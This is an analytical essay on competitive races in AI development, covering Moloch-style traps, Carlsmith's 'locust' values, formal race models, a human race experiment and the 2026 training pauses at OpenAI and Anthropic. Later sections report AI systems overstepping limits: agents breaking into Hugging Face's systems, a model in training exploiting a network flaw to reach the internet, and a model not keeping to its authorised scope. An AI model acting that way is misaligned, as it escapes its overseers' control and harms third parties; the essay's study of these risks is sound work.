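For the lake, Ricón proposes a contract that takes effect only if every owner signs it, with a court to fine anyone who later disconnects their filter. If all the farms are polluting at the start, an owner earns nothing by refusing to sign and $700 a month if everyone signs. Nobody can stay out and profit from the others' filters, as Mike did, because the contract needs every owner's signature. Once it is in force, any fine above $299 a month makes it worth keeping the filter.

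But requiring every signature gives each owner a veto. Ricón considers an owner who refuses to sign unless each of the others pays him *P* dollars a month. He would earn 700 + 999*P* dollars a month, and each of the others would earn 700 − *P*. The lake would be just as clean and the total would still be $700,000, but as *P* approaches $700 he would get nearly all of it. Ricón would leave the courts to decide whether such an owner had any right to pollute. His solution therefore depends on a court with power over everyone involved, which farms on one lake probably have but rival states don't.

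Ricón also gives examples from outside the lake. PayPal and Elon Musk's company X.com were fierce rivals, and many PayPal employees worked 100-hour weeks to win, but the two merged in 2000 when they came to fear a financial crash more than each other. He cites research that found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, although he accepts that there is some evidence of one in labour regulation. Unlike natural selection, people can also look ahead, so if they expect a resource to run short, they can start to adapt before it does.

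Ricón is probably also right that Alexander groups together problems with different causes. One of Alexander's cases is an auction whose odd rules can lead someone to pay $10 for a one-dollar bill. Bidders fall into this trap because they don't foresee where the bidding will go, so explaining the rules beforehand can prevent it. Explaining the rules wouldn't help the fish farmers, who already understand them. Ricón mostly agrees with Alexander about education, where students compete for prestigious credentials.

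### Will the protections last?

Mowshowitz and Ricón mostly describe the world as it is now. Alexander can agree with nearly all of it, because he also thinks that something has been holding Moloch back. He is predicting what will happen once technology has weakened those restraints, and neither critic claims to have refuted that prediction. Mowshowitz accepts that the resistance he describes wouldn't be enough against AGI or another very strong optimiser. Ricón considers people mostly safe until ems or superintelligence arrive. He counts both among the problems that nobody knows how to solve yet, though he thinks designers might be able to build a superintelligent system that respects people's rights.

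These objections don't refute the prediction, but Alexander hasn't shown that it is true. Technology has so far increased spare resources, whereas he expects it to reduce them. As Ricón notes, the Industrial Revolution took rich countries out of the condition of Alexander's rats, and their birth rates have since fallen below two children per woman. Alexander replies, following Bostrom, that people who still want large families may pass on that inclination and become a growing share of the population. That would take many generations, while a computer could copy an em quickly. The case for a rapid loss of spare resources therefore depends heavily on minds that can be copied quickly.

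His prediction is also more doubtful if coordination improves while the other protections weaken. Better ways to check whether rivals are keeping an agreement, for instance, could make up for some of the lost slack.

### Values that only want to expand

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk given in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values could lose in the long run even if developers had learned to make AI systems pursue whatever goals they choose. He sets aside whether human workers can compete with advanced AI, because he is fairly sure that in the long run they can't. Human values might still be competitive, because AI systems could do all the work on people's behalf. A parent who hires a guard to protect their children similarly leaves the work to the guard, but the parent's values direct it.

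Carlsmith thinks that Alexander's essay doesn't separate two problems clearly enough. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off by their own standards, as it does the fish farmers. They would all welcome an agreement, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help people reach such agreements. In the second, some values put their holders at a competitive disadvantage. An agreement may then be impossible, because the winners don't want to stop.

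A common reply is that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after a game theory proof that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), imagines that AI systems with the wrong goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so humans should keep about 99 per cent.

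Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to maximise happiness and a machine that maximises paper clips. Both need resources first, so they can behave the same way until the end, when one makes happy beings and the other makes paper clips.

In the comments on his essay, Christiano explained that he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. Another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. He also argued that an AI system that goes along with its user's short-sighted wishes will do worse than one with no such user. Christiano replied that he was thinking of the wishes people would have on reflection, such as gaining influence while staying in control of it. But he agreed that people might hand their resources to an AI system with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

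Carlsmith's main counterexample is a value system he compares to locusts. Agents with these values want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. The happiness maximiser and the paper-clip machine can't copy that without destroying the resources they wanted to use. Those two could agree not to waste galaxies, but the locusts would refuse because they like burning them.

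The value of a 1 per cent speed advantage depends on the circumstances. If two civilisations start far apart, spread in different directions and keep whatever they reach, the faster one occupies only about 3 per cent more space in the same time, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If they start from the same planet and the first to arrive keeps everything, the faster one gets every galaxy. It also matters whether latecomers can take territory by force. In a comment on Carlsmith's transcript, one reader put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent, so that leaving locusts unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent. Carlsmith isn't an expert on this, but he is surprised by how confident people are.

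Some of his other examples don't depend on space travel. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies than one that will do either. If the most effective strategy involves great suffering, an agent that cares about suffering can't use it without defeating its own purpose. Agents that have to protect fragile humans have a weak point that others lack. Agents that spend less time thinking may win even if they would regret their choices on reflection. This last example seems closest to present-day AI development, since a company can skip a safety review without having unusual values.

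Carlsmith admits that choosing locusts is a bit of a cheat. It would be surprising if no possible values had an advantage over good ones, but that doesn't mean anyone will ever hold the values that do. Locusts' values could, however, develop gradually. Agents that begin to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage, and competition could then favour those that value it a little more. Even so, the process might not end with one type of winner, because which competitor is stronger can depend on the environment, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

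He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious, they would be conscious too. Constant competition might also produce a changing variety of strategies instead of endless copies of one thing. He is more doubtful that kindness to the weak would survive. He thinks a very bad outcome is likely enough that people shouldn't let unlimited competition run its course.

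The usual remedy would be to stop such agents from arising, or at least from becoming powerful. That could mean limits on reproduction, military power, space colonisation or new technology, enforced for a very long time. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because anyone with enough control to enforce the limits could become a tyrant or end learning and discovery. He still concludes that the best futures probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least when it involves locust-like values.

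## When does a race make developers accept more risk?

Carlsmith's locusts compete for as long as there are galaxies left to burn. AI developers could do great harm in a much shorter race if finishing first is worth a lot and safety work takes time. Researchers have used several formal models to study how much safety competitors would give up in such a race. These models are too simple to forecast what developers will do, but they help show which factors matter.

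### A race to build the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. The race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a matter of luck.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
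4. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's victory. The team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

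Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader's safety is *S*, the trailing team can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *S* − *D*. It has to compare two payoffs:

- If it loses, it gets *S*(1 − *e*), which is the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success.
- If it wins, it gets almost *S* − *D*, its own chance of success.

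The rival does better by winning when *S* − *D* is greater than *S*(1 − *e*), or equivalently when *S* is greater than *D*/*e*. A leader that is safer than *D*/*e* therefore gives its rival a reason to overtake it, while a less safe leader takes unnecessary risk because it would win anyway. So the leader chooses *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more, which matches the paper's formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. The trailing team could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as it gets from losing (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent, although neither team has become more capable.

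The size of the lead matters just as much. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 reduces the risk to 20 per cent, and a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes no risk. Two equally capable teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the teams could reach this point gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the other's last cut.

### Why information can raise the risk

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Luck then matters more than precautions, because a team that drops every precaution gains only 1.

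| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes big risks because it would probably lose otherwise. When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks if another team is close behind.

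Teams that know each other's capabilities don't always run the greatest risk, though. If capabilities vary only between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that each know only their own capability run a 78 per cent risk, compared with 67 per cent if they know both.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But more teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

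These results suggest a drawback of public capability rankings, which show a leader how close its rivals are. But I wouldn't take them as an argument for secrecy between states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. Ignorance about capabilities, which makes teams careful in the 2013 model, could therefore make war between states more likely.

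### When every developer shares the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why developers might go too fast. First, a faster developer is more likely to win the commercial prize. Second, a catastrophe caused by one developer would destroy every developer's stake, but each counts only its own loss.

The main example has three developers and covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses the top human experts in every field. Racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common limit that is best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and treats them as illustrative.

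At racing speed, another month of delay would remove 8.3 points of hazard, on a scale where a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe is about 139 points. The delay would also make the prize worth 0.25 per cent less to a developer. Each of the three developers counts only a third of the hazard, so each would want the delay to remove at least 0.75 points. It removes far more than that, so the developers would slow down if they weren't competing for the prize.

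Gan concludes that the contest explains most of the hurry in this example. The contest explains 65 per cent of the extra risk, on average over the two orders in which Gan removes the two causes. That falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. However, Gan chose a strength for the contest that would make racing developers spend half their computing power on research, so the contest had to account for everything the other factors didn't. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it isn't evidence that the contest is that strong.

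Level teams take no precautions in the 2013 model because they can still get ahead by cutting safety. In Gan's ideal version of open source, every developer publishes its findings at once, so they all stay level whatever they do, and they slow down to the jointly best pace. Real releases fall short of that ideal, since developers publish late and keep some of their research private.

In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Requiring more safety research doesn't replace a limit on speed. If every developer had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent, down from 75 per cent.

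### When carelessness spreads

The developers in these models calculate their best move, but developers might instead copy whoever seems to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more. Some always take precautions, some never do, and the rest start with precautions and then copy their rival's last move.

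A careless developer works *s* times as fast as a careful one and avoids the cost of precautions, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else, and the outcome depends on two conditions.

The first is about what is best for the developers as a group. If all of them are careless, they win prizes *s* times as fast but keep them only with probability 1 − *p*. When *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, they would do better if all of them were careful. If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, this condition holds when the risk is above 33 per cent.

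The second threshold determines whether careful or careless behaviour spreads by imitation. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a careful rival and a careless one. A careful developer gets half the prize in the first case and nothing in the second. A careless developer gets the whole prize in the first case and half in the second, and gets it *s* times as fast, but has a probability *p* of ending up with nothing. Being careful pays better on average only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78 per cent when *s* = 1.5.

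| Risk of a setback | Best for the developers | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Harmful |
| 33–78% | Care | Carelessness | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | None |

Regulation therefore backfires when the risk is low and speed is valuable. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which reviews later related models, reports that punishing all unsafe conduct also lowers welfare in some short races. In long races, where steady income matters more than the final prize, careful developers usually do well without regulation. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude in an article for general readers that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate, and that one rule for all races would work badly.

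But "welfare" here is the average payoff of the developers. Han and colleagues get similar results when a setback also hurts the other racers, but the results would change if it harmed the public. If each setback did outsiders nine times as much harm as the prize is worth, universal carelessness would be worse for society whenever the risk was above 3.3 per cent, and regulation would backfire only below that. So a regulator would need to know who bears the harm as well as how likely it is.

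### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to real behaviour. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the imitation models, paired people online and asked each to run an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

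The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs.

The researchers preregistered two hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict their choices in the race. But players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gambles did not predict how they played.

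The incentives make the first result less surprising. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. That move adds a ninth of the maximum risk, so the player can expect about 103 points when the maximum is 60 per cent and 99 when it is 90 per cent. Playing Safe throughout would earn 59. Raising the maximum therefore does little to discourage the first Unsafe move.

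Players in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. The researchers added this group after seeing how the first players behaved. South Africans made up 67 of its 97 players, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent group, so other differences between the players may explain part of the gap. These players also weren't acting against their joint interest, because their maximum risk was below the 13 per cent or so at which the game becomes a dilemma.

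The researchers then looked for other patterns. In their two fullest statistical models, a player who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. This is probably the most useful finding, though the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057) in the type of analysis they had registered in advance.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, those further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the effect was significant in only one of the two full models (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, however, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

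The experiment also can't show that competition makes people take more risks, because every player had a rival. A comparison group playing for the same prize without rivals would have helped. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a careless AI developer can also harm its rivals and the public. People might take more or less risk when others could be harmed.

AI models may not be good substitutes for people in such studies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading language models on the same game and describes their policies as extreme.

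### Is it a stag hunt?

Katzke and Futerman think that racing states are in a stag hunt, in which each side would prefer to be careful if it trusted the other to be careful too. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) claims that AI development is instead a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever the others do. He thinks this makes coordination harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

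Either could be right, depending on how dangerous rushing is. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, rushing gained developer A one point whatever B did. Suppose each developer who rushes also independently has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs both of them three points. If B is careful, A's rushing adds 60 percentage points to the chance of disaster. That is an expected loss of 1.8 points, more than the one point A gains, so A prefers to be careful. If B rushes, a disaster is already likely and A's rushing adds only 24 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.72 points, so A prefers to rush too. Each developer now does best by matching the other, which makes the game a stag hunt.

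If each developer who rushes has only a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, A's rushing adds 10 percentage points to the total risk when B is careful and 9 when B also rushes. The game is then a stag hunt only if each developer loses between 10 and about 11 points in a disaster. If they lose less, it is still a prisoner's dilemma, and if they lose more, both are careful whatever the other does. So in this simple version, the stag hunt fits best when a single careless developer would probably cause a disaster for everyone.

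Developers who can respond to each other over time may have more room to cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can exceed a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. When this happens, they risk a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If this risk is low, the firms can settle into racing, and two evenly matched firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Faster progress on safety and greater patience also favour slowing down. Gan, summarising work on this kind of race, adds that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain.

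Developers' beliefs about the danger therefore matter, as does their trust in one another. A developer who thinks disaster is very unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma where a more worried rival sees a stag hunt. Promises alone wouldn't persuade the less worried developer to slow down, although evidence of danger might.

### What if safety helps a developer win?

The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Han and colleagues assume that precautions slow a developer down. Gan's model leaves customers out of the developers' payoffs, so developers in it can't win business by being safe. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the 2013 paper on the forum LessWrong, objects that systems will have to be safe in at least some ways to work in the real world.

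We can put this objection into the 2013 model. Suppose a team recovers half of what it loses by taking precautions, because they improve its product. Cutting safety then moves a team ahead by only half as much, which has the same effect as doubling the leader's lead. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster falls from 60 to 20 per cent when enmity is 0.5, and from 80 to 60 per cent when enmity is 1. If teams recovered the whole loss, they would have no reason to cut safety.

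This effect is large, so the objection is serious. However, buyers seldom see rare failures and have little reason to pay to prevent harm to others. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable without doing much to prevent the kind of disaster considered in these models.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race may undermine cooperation on responsible development. In terms of the 2013 model, such talk could increase enmity, which raised the risk from 60 to 80 per cent in the example above with no change in the teams' capabilities. In a stag hunt, both sides will rush if each is persuaded that the other will.

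Rendall and colleagues think something like this could happen between the United States and China. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But in their view, China doesn't appear to be racing towards superintelligence so far. If they are right, American efforts to win could provoke China to start racing.

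The objection is less convincing for companies. They would compete for customers and investors even if nobody used the word "race", and they could still see from public rankings who was ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, friendlier language doesn't change the reward for rushing. If a rival state really is racing, refusing to say so won't slow it down. The objection is therefore most convincing when the parties are still unsure of each other's intentions, as Rendall and colleagues believe the two governments are.

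### Would a selfish developer race at all?

Some critics argue that racing is a mistake even for someone who cares only about winning. Katja Grace made such a case in "AI is not an arms race" (*Time*, 2023), and Katzke and Futerman argue that the winner could be ruined too. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers for a country that races: it may lose, it may start a war, or humans may lose control of the AI that wins.

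The 2013 model already allows for a winner that destroys itself, and the teams still race, but they have no way to withdraw. If they did, the critics would sometimes be right. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader expects 0.4 from the race and the trailing team expects 0.2. If either withdrew, the other would have no reason to cut its safety, and the team that withdrew would get 0.5 from its rival's success. Each team would do better to withdraw than to race, even without a promise from the other.

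If enmity is 1, a rival's success is worth nothing to the leader, so the leader gets nothing by withdrawing and 0.2 by racing. Many companies are probably closer to this case, because a company that withdrew could lose its customers, investors and many of its researchers. A government that expects its rival to use powerful AI against it may also see little value in the rival's success.

The number of competitors also matters. If a third team is level with the second and the leader withdraws, the two remaining teams are equally matched and take no precautions. A developer that believes it is the most careful of several may then have a selfish reason to stay in the race, and perhaps an unselfish one, but every developer can believe it is the most careful.

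## Have rival AI developers been able to hold back?

In 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic each held back without waiting for the other, for periods from eleven days to several months. We would not expect this if AI companies could only slow down together. In the same year, though, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and both companies kept releasing new models.

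### What makes restraint easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when competing companies would invest enough in safety. They point out that drug makers also gain by reaching the market early, but that races to the bottom on product safety aren't common in that industry. They think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug makers pay for more of the harm they cause. AI companies face weaker versions of the same pressures.

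The paper lists five factors that make a developer more likely to be careful:

- **High trust:** it expects its rival to be careful.
- **Shared upside:** it gains a lot if both are careful.
- **Low exposure:** it loses little if it is careful and its rival rushes.
- **Low advantage:** it gains little by rushing while its rival is careful.
- **Shared downside:** it does badly if both rush.

The stag hunt described earlier shows how the last four reduce the need for the first. In that game, a developer would be careful only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to be careful too. Each change below, on its own, lowers the required probability to one in three.

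| Factor | Change in the payoff | Confidence needed in the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 50% |
| Shared upside | Both careful: 4 becomes 5 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Careful against a rushing rival: 1 becomes 1.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Rushing against a careful rival: 3 becomes 2 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Both rush: 2 becomes 1.5 | 33% |

Exposure and shared downside need to change by only half a point, while the other two factors need to change by a full point. A developer that gives its rival a one-in-three chance of being careful thinks the rival is twice as likely to be careless, so the payoffs against a careless rival count double. So when rivals distrust one another, it helps most to reduce what a developer loses by being careful alone or to make the outcome worse when both rush.

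Askell and colleagues add that a company can give a rival a reason to trust it by showing that it trusts the rival, and that visibly losing trust has the opposite effect. They also stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

They assume that being first is at least moderately valuable, but admit this may be wrong. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and from how the leader's customers react. If those lessons are worth more than a head start, a company loses little by pausing.

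### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. PC Gamer quotes its original commitment that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls too far behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

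Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

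An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

1. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as safety requires, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a good case for safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
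3. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

The first promise applies when Anthropic's exposure is low, and the second when its trust is high. None of the three promises covers a close race against a careless rival, where a multipolar trap would do the most damage. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

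Rivalry wasn't the only argument for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy required very costly measures, or even a pause, at higher capability levels, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached them. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because a capability rating becomes less reliable once it determines whether the company has to stop. That would be true even if the company had no competitors.

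In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with suitable values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers rivals that develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if its safeguards stay "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements", although the announcement went on to list much the same conditions.

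The last condition does limit a race to the bottom. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to just above 3 if it could show that this added little risk, and a third company with the same clause could do the same. But two companies that both follow the clause can't keep undercutting each other, because each must keep stronger safeguards than the rival it cites. How far they may lower their safeguards still depends on the least careful developer.

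These clauses show that both companies take the trap seriously, but they are weaker evidence that the trap exists, since a company may want to escape a burdensome promise whatever its rivals do.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first paused training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it stopped the reinforcement learning of models meant for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Closer monitoring was a longer-lasting burden, requiring about 20 per cent more computing according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

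On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability the company calls Critical. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for Astra's release but didn't abandon the release.

The second pause was shorter and broader. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which cites the company's own account. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident.

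OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, accepts that the company's new safety checks will slow releases. OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet during training, and has built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, while GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved.

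Anthropic slowed some of its own work too. It announced in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the delay widely known on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

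The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic wants to use it to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

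### How much did holding back cost?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months means three, six weeks is nearly half of that lead, and OpenAI's 11 days is about an eighth.

That makes the pauses easier to reconcile with the race models. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is ahead can take precautions in proportion to its lead. A developer that has a three-month lead and delays for a few weeks behaves much as that model predicts. The pauses do refute the strict version of the trap, in which developers cannot delay even briefly, but they don't show whether a developer would keep waiting while a rival overtook it.

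The delay may also have set Anthropic back by less than its full length. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic kept releasing products during its supposed slowdown. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and the two November models came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Small-scale research during the delay could also help Anthropic make up some of the lost time in its next training run.

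The essay's main criticism is that outsiders can't check the delay. Only Anthropic knew the original start date, and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. The delay therefore gives rivals little reason to trust the company more.

There is some outside evidence, though. In its 26 October filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement would carry legal risk, so even the sceptical essay accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

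The longest delay drew the least attention. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. If he is right, Anthropic gave up much more of its position then than it is likely to lose through the six-week delay, and it did so without a common agreement. But the estimate is his own, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice look large.

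### Fear of danger or fear of blame?

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, which explain the timing better than a steady concern for safety would. An incident is evidence that the systems are dangerous, but it also makes the next failure harder to excuse to customers, courts and politicians. Concern for safety or for reputation alone could therefore have led OpenAI to stop training on 20 September.

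Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. But the company had other reasons to appear careful. It went public on 19 November. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports a lawsuit that seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI, and notes that the Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. A delay also isn't much of a sacrifice if investors like caution. Anthropic's shares rose by about 5 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

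The Mythos delay fits a concern for safety somewhat better, since Amodei did not describe its cost until months later. But fear of being blamed for misuse could have led to the same decision.

Reputation can also help a company hire. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. Competition for talent, which earlier led employers to pay too much for measurable work, here rewards caution if enough researchers care about it. Amodei calls the general idea a "race to the top".

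In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the recruitment tactic but warns that candidates may praise a practice partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about what matters to recruits. His more serious objection is that by staying at the frontier to influence other developers, Anthropic encourages them to race too. He thinks a company could set the same example from second place, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate.

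Askell and colleagues note that fear of lawsuits may not make a company careful enough about the worst disasters, because it can't pay for more harm than it can afford. For example, suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Liability should therefore do more to prevent break-ins and leaks than to prevent catastrophes.

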